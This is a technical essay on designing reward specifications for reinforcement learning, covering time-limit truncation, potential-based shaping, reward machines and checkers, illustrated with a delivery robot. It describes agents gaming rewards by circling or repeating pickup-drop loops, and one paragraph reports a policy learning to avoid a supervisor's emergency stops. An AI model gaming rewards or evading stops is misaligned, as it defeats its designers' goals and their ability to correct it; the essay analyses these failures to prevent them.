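The neutral reward did badly in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021), which compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. Agents trained with it scored close to 0 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, on a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's level. The positive formula scored above 0.9 on all six tasks. All eight formulas scored at least 0.88 on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where only the time limit ends an episode. The choice of formula made a large difference only in the other four tasks, where the robot's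 own behaviour could end the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues suggest this happens because the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent from the expert early in training, so D is low and the neutral reward is mostly negative. The agent then learns to end the episode before it has learned to walk. A per-step formula that suits one set of endings can therefore fail on another. Giving each ending its own value at least lets an author treat success and failure differently.

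### Time limits that are not endings

If the learning algorithm treats a truncation, such as the delivery robot's 500-step limit, as a terminal state, it corrupts its value estimate V(s), the future reward it predicts from state s.

Many algorithms improve this estimate by bootstrapping, which means using their own prediction for the next state. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, they move V(s) towards a target:

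- r, if s′ is terminal;
- r + γV(s′), otherwise.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a time limit that isn't part of the task belongs in the second case. Suppose the delivery robot is 10 steps from the dock. Counting only the time and docking lines, without discounting, its position is worth 10 − 2 = 8. The next step gives a reward of −0.2 and leads to a position worth 8.2, so the target is 8. If the time limit falls on that step and the algorithm treats it as terminal, the target is −0.2. If this happens on one visit in four, the estimate settles near 5.95 instead of 8.

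The opposite mistake, where the simulator marks a collision as a truncation, is just as harmful. The target for crashing 10 steps from the dock can then also be about 8, as if the robot could still deliver the parcel.

Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent in 200-step episodes, bootstrapping at the time limit, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits them with showing that confusing time limits with true terminations costs 20–40% of performance on standard robot tasks. However, their paper presents these results as learning curves and does not give that figure.

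Some time limits are part of the task. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car can cross the line on a path that would lead to a crash just afterwards, whereas if it is a truncation, the car learns to drive as if the race continued. In such tasks, the agent needs to know how much time is left, because the same position is worth less near the end. A language could therefore reject a terminal time limit unless the policy receives the remaining time as an input.

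Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that how an ending is labelled can change behaviour even when the reward stays the same. They fine-tuned a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft while a supervisor could trigger an emergency stop. In one test, they set the added reward to zero, so the policy should not have changed. But when each stop counted as a termination, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened because the method also rewards actions that the original policy would choose, and a termination cuts off all of that future reward. They therefore treated stops as truncations.

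### Gymnasium's two flags

Gymnasium's predecessor, Gym, originally returned a single flag, `done`, for every kind of ending. The diagnostic data included an entry for whether a time limit had caused the ending, but many programmers did not know about it. In July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a standard learning algorithm) handled time limits correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

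Version 0.26 of Gym replaced `done` with the `terminated` and `truncated` flags that Gymnasium still uses. The developers had considered keeping one flag and storing the reason the episode ended inside it, but old code would have kept running and ignored the reason. With two flags, `step()` returns five values instead of four, so old code that expects four stops with an error. This small restriction on the interface requires no new language.

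A programmer can erase the distinction between termination and truncation with one line, `done = terminated or truncated`. The combined flag is fine for deciding when to reset the simulator, but using it in the value target brings back the error of treating a truncation as a termination. Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* also describes skipping the bootstrap after a truncation as an option for users who accept the error. The interface alone therefore does not catch this mistake. If the framework computed the target itself from the declared kind of ending, programmers could not make it.

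Other libraries have adopted the split, including *Jaxnasium* (2026) and recent versions of Gymnax. Adoption does not show that programmers now make fewer errors, and no study seems to have compared training code from before and after the change.

### Listing the endings

A restricted language could go further and require an entry for every ending. The simulator's author would supply the names, and the reward's author would fill in the rest:

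```
docked:      terminal,   value 10
collision:   terminal,   value -20
step_limit:  truncation
```

A specification cannot omit the value of a collision, because the language has no way to declare a terminal ending without one. A truncation needs no value, since the algorithm uses its estimate of future reward instead. The framework must also prevent anything outside the specification's list from ending an episode, or an unlisted ending could again receive a value of zero by default, without warning.

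Some existing tools already implement parts of this rule. According to mjlab's *Terminations*, authors register each ending by name and can mark it as a truncation, but mjlab reports every other ending as a terminal failure, so docking and collision would produce the same signal. Isaac Lab has reward terms that penalise terminations, but authors can leave them out. In BEHAVIOR's *termination condition base*, part of a simulator for household robots, the author has to specify whether each kind of ending counts as a success. If the author leaves this out, the program raises an error when it needs the value.

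Requiring a value does not ensure that the author chooses a good one. If the author gives collisions −5, crashing at step 5 returns −6, which is still better than the −10 for docking after 100 steps. The checker can catch this only if the author also declares that docking is preferable to collision, which lets it compare the worst docking with the best collision. Under the time and docking lines, docking at step 500 returns −90, and a collision at step 1 returns −0.2 plus its terminal value, so that value must be below −89.8. If the author can guarantee that docking takes at most 150 steps, the worst docking returns −20, and a collision value of −20 is enough. A badly chosen value is therefore classed as *caught if declared*.

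The author also has to rank failure to finish against the other endings. A robot that waits for all 500 steps loses 100, while one that crashes at step 5 loses only 21, including the −20 collision penalty. If the robot cannot find the dock, crashing is the better choice. The collision value would have to be below −99.8 for waiting all 500 steps to be better than crashing at any step.

Some endings need a rule about whether the model should learn from the episode. *ScienceIDE* (2026) trains a language model to repair scientific code and classifies how each attempt ended before deciding how it counts. If an attempt runs out of turns or space for its response, its score still counts towards the average for its group of attempts, but the model does not learn directly from the attempt's text. The system handles infrastructure timeouts and grading errors separately.

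Even an explicit rule can be wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model training run that excluded every response cut off by the length limit. Many legitimate responses were long, so this rule discarded most of the data, and learning stalled without an error message. The remedy was to raise the limit. A list of endings would have made the exclusion visible, but the flaw is *not caught*, because the harm depends on how many responses reach the limit during training.

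## Restricting shaping to forms that leave the best policy unchanged

Even when every ending has a value, a robot that explores at random may never reach the dock and receive the reward for a delivery. Shaping gives it smaller rewards along the way, but an agent can collect those instead of doing the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It got a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

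Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the shaping reward and gave a form that avoids them. The author assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that adding F to a reward function leaves the same policies optimal. If the potential rises as the bicycle nears the goal, riding away loses as much shaping reward as riding closer earned, so a full circle earns none (ignoring discounting).

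### Why the shaping cancels out

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for episodes that end. Suppose an episode visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)].

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to

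γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the start state is set before it acts. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the other term, γᴺΦ(s_N), is zero, and shaping changes the return of every episode from a given start by the same amount. In a task that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Without discounting, the theorem applies only to tasks that are certain to end whatever the agent does.

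The proof also covers policies that aren't optimal. From any starting state, shaping doesn't change the difference between two policies' expected returns, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, as Klassen points out. This matters because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy.

### The potential at the end of an episode

In the delivery robot example, the potential is minus the distance to the dock in metres, and there is no discounting. The robot starts 10 m away, so Φ(s₀) = −10. If the potential is zero at every terminal state, shaping adds 0 − (−10) = 10 to the return of each finished episode, whether the robot docked or hit a wall.

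Suppose the author forgets this condition and uses minus the distance everywhere. Docking still gains 10, because the distance at the dock is zero. A collision 6 m from the dock gains only −6 − (−10) = 4. The shaping now rewards docking more than collisions, and collisions near the dock more than collisions far from it.

That apparent improvement can hide a flaw in the true reward, the part that measures the outcome wanted. With only the time and docking lines, docking returned −10 and an early crash −1. If that crash happens 9.5 m from the dock, the faulty shaping raises the two returns to 0 and −0.5, so docking scores higher. If someone later removes the shaping, crashing scores higher again. With the correct shaping, docking returns 0 and the crash returns 9, so the flaw stays visible. The theorem guarantees that correct shaping preserves the best policy under the true reward, even when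 that policy is bad.

In Grześ's example of this mistake, an agent chooses between two terminal states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. For any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1, the shaped reward favours the second state. He had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward on the last step to zero, but that leaves the shaping rewards from earlier steps in place. The robot that crashes 6 m from the dock would still keep the gain of about 4 it had built up before the crash.

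Without discounting, any constant could replace zero, provided all terminal states share it. With discounting, a constant C contributes γᴺC, which depends on when the episode ends, so it would give the agent a reason to hurry or delay.

The right potential at a time limit depends on the learning algorithm. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. This is correct if the algorithm counts nothing after the cutoff. If the algorithm bootstraps from the last state s′, Φ(s′) must keep its usual value. Shaping lowers the learned value of each state by Φ, so the γΦ(s′) in the last shaping reward is needed to cancel the −γΦ(s′) in the bootstrapped value.

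### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy under some choice of transition probabilities and true reward.

Without discounting, a shaping term is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it adds the same total along every route between the same two states. Suppose it adds 3 along one route and 5 along another. If the true reward makes the first route better by 1, the shaped reward makes the second better by 1. A term that adds the same total along every route is always a difference of potentials, where each state's potential is the total collected on the way there from a fixed reference state.

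The converse concerns all possible tasks, so a term of another form may be harmless in a particular task. For example, a bonus with the same expected value for every action in every state leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. To use that larger set, a checker would need information about how the task's states follow from one another, which for a robot means analysing the physics simulator. Without that information, a language that has to guarantee safety can allow only potential-based terms, so it rejects some harmless ones.

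### A slot for the potential

A language can enforce the form by never letting the author write the shaping reward. The author writes only the potential, in a slot of its own:

```
reward:
    time:        -0.2 per step
    docked:      terminal,   value 10
    collision:   terminal,   value -20
    step_limit:  truncation

shaping:
    potential:   -distance
```

The compiler, which translates the specification into runnable code, then produces γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It already has the list of ways an episode can end, so it can set the potential to zero at the two terminal states and keep its value at the step limit. The author cannot use this slot to write shaping that changes the best policy. The author also cannot mix up the old and new states, because the potential is a function of one state.

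The compiler has to take γ from the training configuration. An author who writes the formula by hand might well leave γ out, because the correct version seems to reward doing nothing. At γ = 0.99, a robot parked 10 m from the dock receives −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 per step. Over an endless wait, the discounted sum of these rewards is 10, the same as for any other behaviour. Dropping γ removes the 0.1 but in effect adds a penalty of 0.01 per metre of distance on every step, which changes the task.

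What the framework does to the reward afterwards can also change the best policy. Multiplying the shaping by the length of a step, as mjlab does by default, is safe because it only rescales the potential. But a clipped gain may no longer match the later loss that should cancel it, so the language would have to reject clipping of either the shaping or the total reward.

The slot would also have stopped the robot from hovering beside the dock to collect reward from the repaired distance line. With 1/(distance + 0.1) as the potential, the robot gains about 9 once for coming within 1 cm of the dock and nothing for staying there. The speed line can similarly be replaced by a potential of −10 times the distance, which gives the robot 100 for the drive to the dock, as the speed line did, but nothing for circling.

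A potential can also depend on the dock's exact position without the deployed robot needing to know it. The proof does not require the agent to see the state, and an operator who scores the robot in a real building can omit the shaping without changing how policies rank.

### Shaping entered as true reward

An author can still write `speed: 1.0 per m/s` under `reward` instead. The compiler then treats speed as a goal in itself, and the robot circles as before. For the language as a whole, the verdict on policy-changing shaping is therefore *caught if declared*, where the author declares a term as shaping by choosing which section to put it in.

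Published work suggests that authors would often get this choice wrong. Knox and colleagues closely studied eight driving papers with shaped rewards. None of the eight separated shaping from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged using shaping at all. One of those two reported that its car missed the best racing lines partly because its reward encouraged it to stay in the centre of the track.

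The existing tool *goodhart*, by audieleon, also depends on declarations. It checks reward configurations against 44 rules, including one for shaping loops and one based on the theorem of Ng and colleagues. The project includes a proof of both directions of the theorem, which the proof checker Lean has verified. But the tool analyses a list of reward sources that the reward's author writes beside the function, with entries such as "velocity, per step, 0.5". In the project's own example, the list gives the control cost as −0.001 per step, while the function multiplies that number by the sum of the squared motor commands. The proof covers only the theorem, so the reward's author still has to make sure that the list matches the code.

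A separate slot for shaping at least shows which terms the designer counted as reward and which as shaping. A reviewer can then check whether each line in the `reward` section describes an outcome someone wants. Knox and colleagues also recommend reporting the true return and the shaped return separately, which a compiler can do automatically when the specification keeps the two in different sections.

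### Potentials that change over time

The potential may also depend on time. Grześ notes that his analysis applies to changing potentials, which Devlin and Kudenko studied in 2012. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t), and the intermediate terms in the sum still cancel because each step subtracts what the previous step added.

Shaping with a potential can change the best policy if the potential's formula changes during an episode and the code recomputes the old state's potential with the new formula. Suppose there is no discounting, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in the first half of the episode and minus twice that distance in the second. A robot that backs away by 3 m before the switch loses 3 and gains 6 by returning afterwards, for a net gain of 3. If the code instead uses the old state's original potential, the switch subtracts the robot's current distance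 in metres from its reward, which cancels the gain. A compiler can prevent the mistake by computing each potential once and storing it for the next step.

Potentials can also change between episodes, for example when the agent learns them during training. The shaping rewards in each episode still add up correctly if the potential stays fixed within it. But the agent's value estimates include the old potential, so they are wrong by the size of the change until the agent relearns them.

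### A comparison on hospital data

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, compared rewards built from potentials with free-form reward code on three intensive-care problems: drugs and fluids for sepsis (7,501 patients), ventilator settings (2,168) and the dose of kidney dialysis (857). A language model wrote a potential between 0 and 1 that rises as a patient's readings approach normal and counts old readings for less. It also fades as the stay goes on. The reward was

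R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a),

where C(a) is a cost for heavier treatment and λ its weight. The researchers trained policies on past records, since they could not experiment on patients. They then estimated each policy's return by reweighting those records towards the treatments it would have chosen. Higher numbers are better:

| Source of the reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
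| Potentials, written by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |
| Potentials, written by GPT-OSS-20B | −12.4 | −18.4 | −39.5 |
| Free-form code, written by GPT-5 | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| Free-form code, written by Qwen3-Max | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
| Hand-written, based on changes in readings | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |

The potentials clearly outperformed free-form code on sepsis. On dialysis, the 95% interval for the best result (−52.7 to −16.5) includes every other figure in that column.

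The potentials had advantages besides their form. Xu and colleagues generated 20 candidates for each problem and selected among them using three scores, whereas the free-form models wrote one function in a single pass. The prompt for the potentials also included statistics on each reading and its correlation with death, while the free-form prompt had only a task description and a list of readings. A fair test of the form would give both the same prompt, number of attempts and selection method.

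The metrics are weak as well. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the rewards used to calculate the returns in the table, so the returns measure agreement with that model's judgement rather than survival. A second metric, how often a policy chose the same treatment as clinicians did for patients who survived, was 27.7% on sepsis for GPT-4's potentials and 27.6% for GPT-5's free-form code.

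In the closest thing to a direct test, the researchers removed the potential differences and kept the rest of the method. For ventilation, the correlation between a patient's total reward and a score based on survival and organ function fell from 0.69 to 0.41. But that score was one of those they had used to select the reward, and the correlation shows how the reward rates past treatment, not how well a trained policy would treat patients.

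The study also doesn't test the theorem, because its reward consists only of the potential and the treatment cost, with no true reward for the shaping to preserve. Xu and colleagues prove that the treatment cost changes the best policy. Their return includes γᵀΦ(s_T), which represents the patient's condition at the final hour T, so the potential must be able to take nonzero values at the end. If a compiler set it to zero at discharge and death, only the treatment cost would vary between policies, and the best policy would be to treat nobody. In a language with a shaping slot, the patient's final condition would have to go in the `reward` section as the value of the ending, where a clinician could question it.

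The same cancellation undercuts the paper's argument that the fading potential forces the agent to stabilise patients early. If two patients start in the same condition and leave at the same hour in the same condition, the agent receives the same total reward from the potential for both, even if one recovered days sooner.

The prompt's code template works much like a shaping slot, since it fixes the difference formula and leaves the model to fill in the potential, but Python does not enforce the template. All three example rewards in the paper's appendix use an undefined name, such as `base_potential`, so they would stop with an error if run as printed. A compiler that checks names would reject them before training.

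### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem does not cover how quickly an agent finds the best policy. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same.

Adding a constant to the potential can affect learning even when it doesn't change the ranking of policies. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the dock in metres, and zero once the episode ends. A robot that crashes 6 m from the dock then gets a shaping reward of about 6 on that step. Docking from there would have earned the same total shaping reward, so crashing has no advantage overall, but a robot that has never docked cannot have learned this yet. Using 10 minus the distance as the potential changes the crash reward from 6 to −4 and, without discounting, leaves the ranking of policies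 unchanged.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. Suppose the delivery robot has a top speed of 1 m/s and its true reward is the one in the code above. A position d metres from the dock is worth 10 − 2d, since each metre takes 10 steps and reduces the reward by 2. With this potential, every step straight towards the dock earns 0 and a step directly away earns −0.4, so the robot learns of a mistake at once. Nobody knows these values in advance for a hard task, but an estimate can help. In a grid experiment by Ng and colleagues, moves succeeded about 80% of the time, so they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left.

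*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid, reports that most successes in robotics used simpler shaping that can change the best policy, and that reports of faster learning with potentials came mainly from grid worlds and other small systems. Free-form shaping can also help an agent learn a task it would otherwise fail, and a guarantee about the best policy is no use to an agent that never learns the task. In the DoorKey-8×8 grid, Wang and colleagues raised the success rate from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with shaping code that a language model wrote and revised.

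Some of that shaping could be expressed as a potential. A bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key becomes a potential of 0.2 while the agent holds it, so the agent loses the 0.2 when it drops the key or the episode ends. Wang and colleagues note that an ordinary bonus can change which behaviour is best even if the agent can collect it only once. Potentials can also be derived from a finite description of the task, such as from the number of stages left.

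Other advice, such as "steer smoothly", is about actions rather than states. Later work extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, but a plain penalty on jerky steering does not have that form either. If jerky steering wears out the motors or upsets passengers, it is a real cost and belongs in the true reward. If the penalty is only a hint for early training, the language could accept it in a third section for temporary shaping. This section would allow any formula, but the formula's weight must reach zero by a declared point in training. Knox and colleagues point out that the original best policy is restored once such shaping ends. The compiler can check the schedule because the weight depends only on the training step, but it cannot determine how much further training the agent needs to unlearn the hint.

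## Using a finite description to answer questions before training

A shaping potential based on the number of stages left works only if the author has written the task as stages. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines, which have this form. A reward machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. It moves between them as events happen, and each move gives a reward. Because the author lists every state and every move, a checker can examine all of them before training.

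### A reward machine for the delivery robot

Suppose the robot now has to fetch the parcel from a shelf before it drives to the dock, and the author adds a bonus of 2 for picking the parcel up. Docking is worth 10, a collision −20 and each step −0.2. As a reward machine, the task looks like this:

```
start: empty

empty:
    collision   -> crashed,     -20.2
    pickup      -> carrying,      1.8
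    otherwise   -> empty,        -0.2

carrying:
    collision   -> crashed,     -20.2
    dock        -> delivered,     9.8
    drop        -> empty,        -0.2
    otherwise   -> carrying,     -0.2
```

In each state, the machine applies the first rule that matches. Every amount includes the time penalty. `delivered` and `crashed` are terminal states. The machine does not include the 500-step limit because that limit is a truncation.

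The formal definition starts from a set P of events, here pickup, drop, dock and collision. A simple reward machine then consists of:

- a finite set of states U, here `empty` and `carrying`;
- a start state u₀ in U;
- a finite set of terminal states F;
- a function δᵤ(u, σ) that gives the next state;
- a function δᵣ(u, σ) that gives the reward.

Here u is the current state and σ is the set of events that are true on this step. Four events allow 2⁴ = 16 such sets, so each function has 2 × 16 = 32 entries. A separate labelling function computes σ from the robot's action and the simulator's state before and after that action.

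Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a more general machine, in which each state supplies a whole reward function instead of a number. This removes most of the restriction, because a general machine with a single state can hold any reward that depends only on the current step, including the delivery robot's original Python code. The checks below therefore need simple machines. The speed line does not fit into a simple machine because speed can take any value, so the author would have to replace it with events such as "faster than 1 m/s".

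*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a newer definition that gives each machine one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for failure. For the delivery robot, these would be `delivered` and `crashed`. Naming these states is useful for checking.

### Finding rewards that can never occur

If the author mistypes the pickup rule so that it leads back to `empty`, the robot can never reach `carrying`, and no delivery earns the docking reward.

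A checker finds unreachable states with a graph search. It marks the start state and every state its rules lead to, then repeats this from each newly marked state until it finds no more. Any rule in an unmarked state is dead. For the delivery robot, the search needs at most 32 table lookups. The number of event sets doubles with each added event, so a machine with 20 events has about a million entries per state. Working with the rules directly avoids most of these lookups, but the checker must then determine whether each rule's condition can ever be the first to match. This is hard in the worst case but quick for short conditions like these.

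The verdict is *rejected*, because the author has no reason to write a reward that cannot occur and doesn't need to declare anything for this check. Running the same search backwards from `delivered` finds states from which success is impossible. The checker should only warn about these states, because they may be intended, for example if a dropped parcel breaks.

The search assumes that any set of events can happen on any step, so if it finds no way to reach a reward, no simulator could produce that reward. If it does find a way, the simulator might still never produce the reward, for instance because the gripper is too weak to lift the parcel.

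*ARM-FM* (2025) uses language models to write reward machines and a second model to review each draft. The reviewer is prompted to check that every state handles every relevant event and that the size of the rewards does not encourage reward hacking, meaning high reward without the intended result. For a simple machine, a short program can check the first point exactly and part of the second by looking for cycles that yield reward.

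### Finding cycles that pay

The machine above contains such a cycle. Picking up the parcel gives a reward of 1.8 and dropping it gives −0.2, so each repetition adds 1.6. Over 500 steps, a robot that alternates between the two receives 400, while one that delivers the parcel in 100 steps receives 2 + 10 − 20 = −8.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding routes through a graph, detects these cycles. The checker gives every non-terminal state a score of zero. In each round it raises a state's score if some rule leads there with a higher total, using the scores from the round before:

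| | `empty` | `carrying` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| After round 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

In a machine with two non-terminal states, a route that never repeats a state has at most one move, so a score that still rises in round 2 must come from a cycle. In general, the checker needs one round per non-terminal state and evaluates every rule once per round. This machine has seven rules, so the check takes 2 × 7 = 14 rule evaluations.

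With discounting, no cycle can yield infinite reward, so the checker has to compare totals. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a tiny decision problem in which the agent chooses which events happen, and solve it by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that follow. They use the result to compute shaping potentials, but it also serves as a check. At γ = 0.99, picking up and dropping the parcel forever earns a total of about 80.5, while picking it up and docking at once earns about 11.5, so the best plan in the machine never delivers anything.

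Like the bound on repeated rewards, this check gives false alarms for tasks that are meant to continue, such as patrolling a building. A machine for such a task may have no terminal states, but their absence is not a reliable test, because a walking task is also meant to continue and may have a terminal state that is reached only when the robot falls. An accepting state is a reliable sign that the task is meant to finish. The verdict is *caught if declared*, and the declaration is a single word in the specification.

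### Comparing two versions of a reward

The author repairs the machine by adding a third state, `dropped`, which the robot enters when it drops the parcel. Picking the parcel up again returns the robot to `carrying` but earns no bonus, so the reward for that step is −0.2. Each cycle now gives a total reward of −0.4.

To find out what the change affects, a checker runs both machines on the same events. It starts with the pair of start states, tries all 16 event sets, compares the two rewards for each, and repeats this for each new pair of states it reaches. If it finds no difference in any of these pairs, the two versions give the same rewards for every sequence of events. The old machine has two non-terminal states and the new one has three, so there are at most 6 pairs to check, with 16 comparisons each, or 96 in total.

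Here the checker finds that the old and new versions differ on the sequence pickup, drop, pickup. For the second pickup, the old version gives a reward of 1.8 and the new one gives −0.2. Tests that contained only successful deliveries would have missed this difference.

Some differences between two reward machines never matter, because the environment cannot produce the events that reveal them. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that if two machines differ on a sequence the environment can produce, they also differ on one below a certain length. That limit grows exponentially with the size of the environment. Tracking the environment's state along with the states of both machines usually gives a much lower limit. If a sequence repeats a combination of these states before the difference appears, removing the steps in between leaves a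 shorter sequence that still reveals the difference. With 1,000 environment states and 6 pairs of machine states, there are 6,000 combinations, so the checker never has to look beyond 6,000 steps. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) removes cycles in the same way to limit how long its runs have to be.

Two machines can still be compared when their own moves are random. *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (2013) shows how to decide efficiently whether two such machines give the same expected total on every input. If they don't, a randomised version of the procedure also returns an input on which they differ.

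### SPECTRL and the ordering of attempts

Authors can also describe the task in a higher-level language and let a compiler build the machine. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, present a tool called SPECTRL that does this. Its language has four constructs: achieve a condition, do so while ensuring another condition, do one task after another, or do either of two tasks. The delivery becomes:

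```
achieve (reach shelf; reach dock) ensuring avoid obstacles
```

The compiler turns this into a task monitor, a finite-state machine with registers that store real numbers. The states record which subtasks the robot has completed, and the registers record how well it has met each condition. For each basic condition, the author supplies a score that is positive exactly when the condition holds. For example, the score for "reach x" is 1 minus the distance to x. Joining conditions with "and" gives the lowest of their scores, and joining them with "or" gives the highest.

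A task monitor can only stay at its current stage or move forward. A robot therefore cannot return to an earlier stage to collect credit for it again, so an author cannot write a specification that keeps rewarding the robot for picking up and dropping the same object. The same restriction prevents the author from describing a patrol that goes on forever.

SPECTRL rewards a whole attempt at once. A finished attempt gets a reward based on its registers. An unfinished one would get minus infinity, which teaches the agent nothing, so the compiler replaces this with partial credit:

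α + 2C_u(d − D) + C_ℓ.

Here α is the best score the robot reached for moving on from its current stage, d is the number of moves on the longest path to that stage, and D is the number of moves on the longest path through the whole monitor. The author has to declare C_u, an upper limit on the size of α, and C_ℓ, a number below the reward of every finished attempt.

With a simplified monitor where D = 2, distances are up to 11 m, C_u = 10 and C_ℓ = 0, a robot that never reaches the shelf gets a reward between −50 and −39. One that reaches the shelf but not the dock gets between −30 and −19, and one that finishes gets more than 0.

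Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if one attempt has a higher reward than another before this shaping, it still does afterwards. When actions have no random effects, each policy always produces the same attempt from a given start, so the best policy stays the best. When actions do have random effects, the best policy can change, which cannot happen with potential-based shaping. Suppose policy A finishes the task half the time and policy B finishes it 40% of the time. Both get a shaped reward of 1 when they finish, but otherwise A gets −50 and B gets −19. Their averages are −24.5 and −11, so B scores higher even though it completes the task less often.

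A false declaration can even make the ordering wrong. If the dock is 40 m from the shelf but C_u is still 10, a robot that has just reached the shelf gets −20 − 39 = −59, which is less than a robot gets for stopping just short of it. Interval analysis could remove this risk by computing C_u from the declared size of the building.

The partial credit also affects safety. A second part of the theorem guarantees that, under the compiler's reward, an unfinished attempt in a later stage scores at least as high as one in an earlier stage. A robot that reaches the shelf and then drives through an obstacle therefore scores at least as high as one that never moves, even though the specification treats both as failures.

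In experiments with a simulated robot moving in two dimensions, SPECTRL learned seven tasks that involved reaching up to five points in order while avoiding an obstacle. Its success rate came close to 100% in all five runs on five of the tasks, and in four of five runs on the two longest. A method that used the specification's score as the reward, but gave the policy no record of completed subtasks, did poorly on the three longest tasks because the right move from a given point depended on where the robot had already been.

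### What counting costs

A finite machine cannot count without limit. If the robot reads a number n from an order slip and has to deliver n parcels, a reward machine needs separate states for every possible n.

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) removes this limit. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) comes from software monitoring and describes which sequences of events are acceptable. Its formulas can store values and branch on them. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula to describe what must come next, and the current formula replaces the machine's state.

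In one experiment, an agent on a grid of letters saw a number N between 1 and 10, then had to visit B once, C once and D N times, in that order. Agents with RML rewards learned the task for every N. The comparison method, counting reward automata, adds counters to a reward machine, but someone still has to list the events it can recognise. The researchers had listed numbers only up to 3, and agents using this method failed when N was higher. The researchers chose this limit arbitrarily, so the result shows how much less an RML author has to write, but little about which method learns better. For N up to 3, agents using counting reward automata learned faster when they reused each experience for every machine state.

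Another comparison used a task that depends on whether the agent has seen the letter A at least M times. A finite machine needs more branches as M grows, while the RML formula stays the same size. However, for M = 3, the paper's text requires C after fewer than three As and D otherwise, but its printed formula swaps C and D. Comparing the formula with a small finite machine for the same task would reveal this error on the sequence A, B, C.

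RML's expressive power makes such comparisons harder to guarantee. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Minsky's 1967 result that a machine with two counters can compute anything a Turing machine can. If a reward language has two unlimited counters, no procedure can always determine whether a reward is reachable, whether some cycle yields reward, or whether two versions assign the same rewards. Donnelly and colleagues leave open whether RML is decidable, but its formulas can count up, count down and test the result, and two such counts are enough for Minsky's construction. They also note that simple learning algorithms lose their usual guarantee of convergence when a monitor has infinitely many possible states.

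Pushdown reward machines add a single stack, a memory from which the machine can read only the most recent item. A task can then require as many deliveries as pickups. A checker can still decide which states are reachable and whether two deterministic machines accept the same sequences.

Declaring a limit on each count also makes the checks possible again. The delivery robot's episodes last at most 500 steps, so it cannot drop the parcel more than 500 times. Adding a counter that runs from 0 to 500 gives a machine 501 copies of each original state. Comparing two such machines requires checking at most about 251,000 pairs for each pair of original states, which is easy. With two such counters in each machine, the maximum rises to about 63 billion.

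### Analysing a declared list of rewards

Most existing rewards are not reward machines, and rewriting them takes work. audieleon's tool *goodhart*, which accompanies a 2026 paper by Sheridan, avoids this by checking the declared list of reward sources instead of the code. For the speed and docking lines, the list might be:

```
speed:      per step,   1.0
docking:    terminal,   10.0
max_steps:  500
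```

A robot that circles at 1 m/s for 500 steps collects 500 from the speed line. One that drives straight to the dock collects 100 from that line and 10 for docking, a total of 110. The list alone gives the 500 and the 10, which is enough to raise a warning, but calculating the 110 also requires knowing that the trip takes 100 steps. The tool's own example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which an agent learned to circle through the same targets instead of finishing the race. The tool reports a value of 800 for the loop and 100 for finishing.

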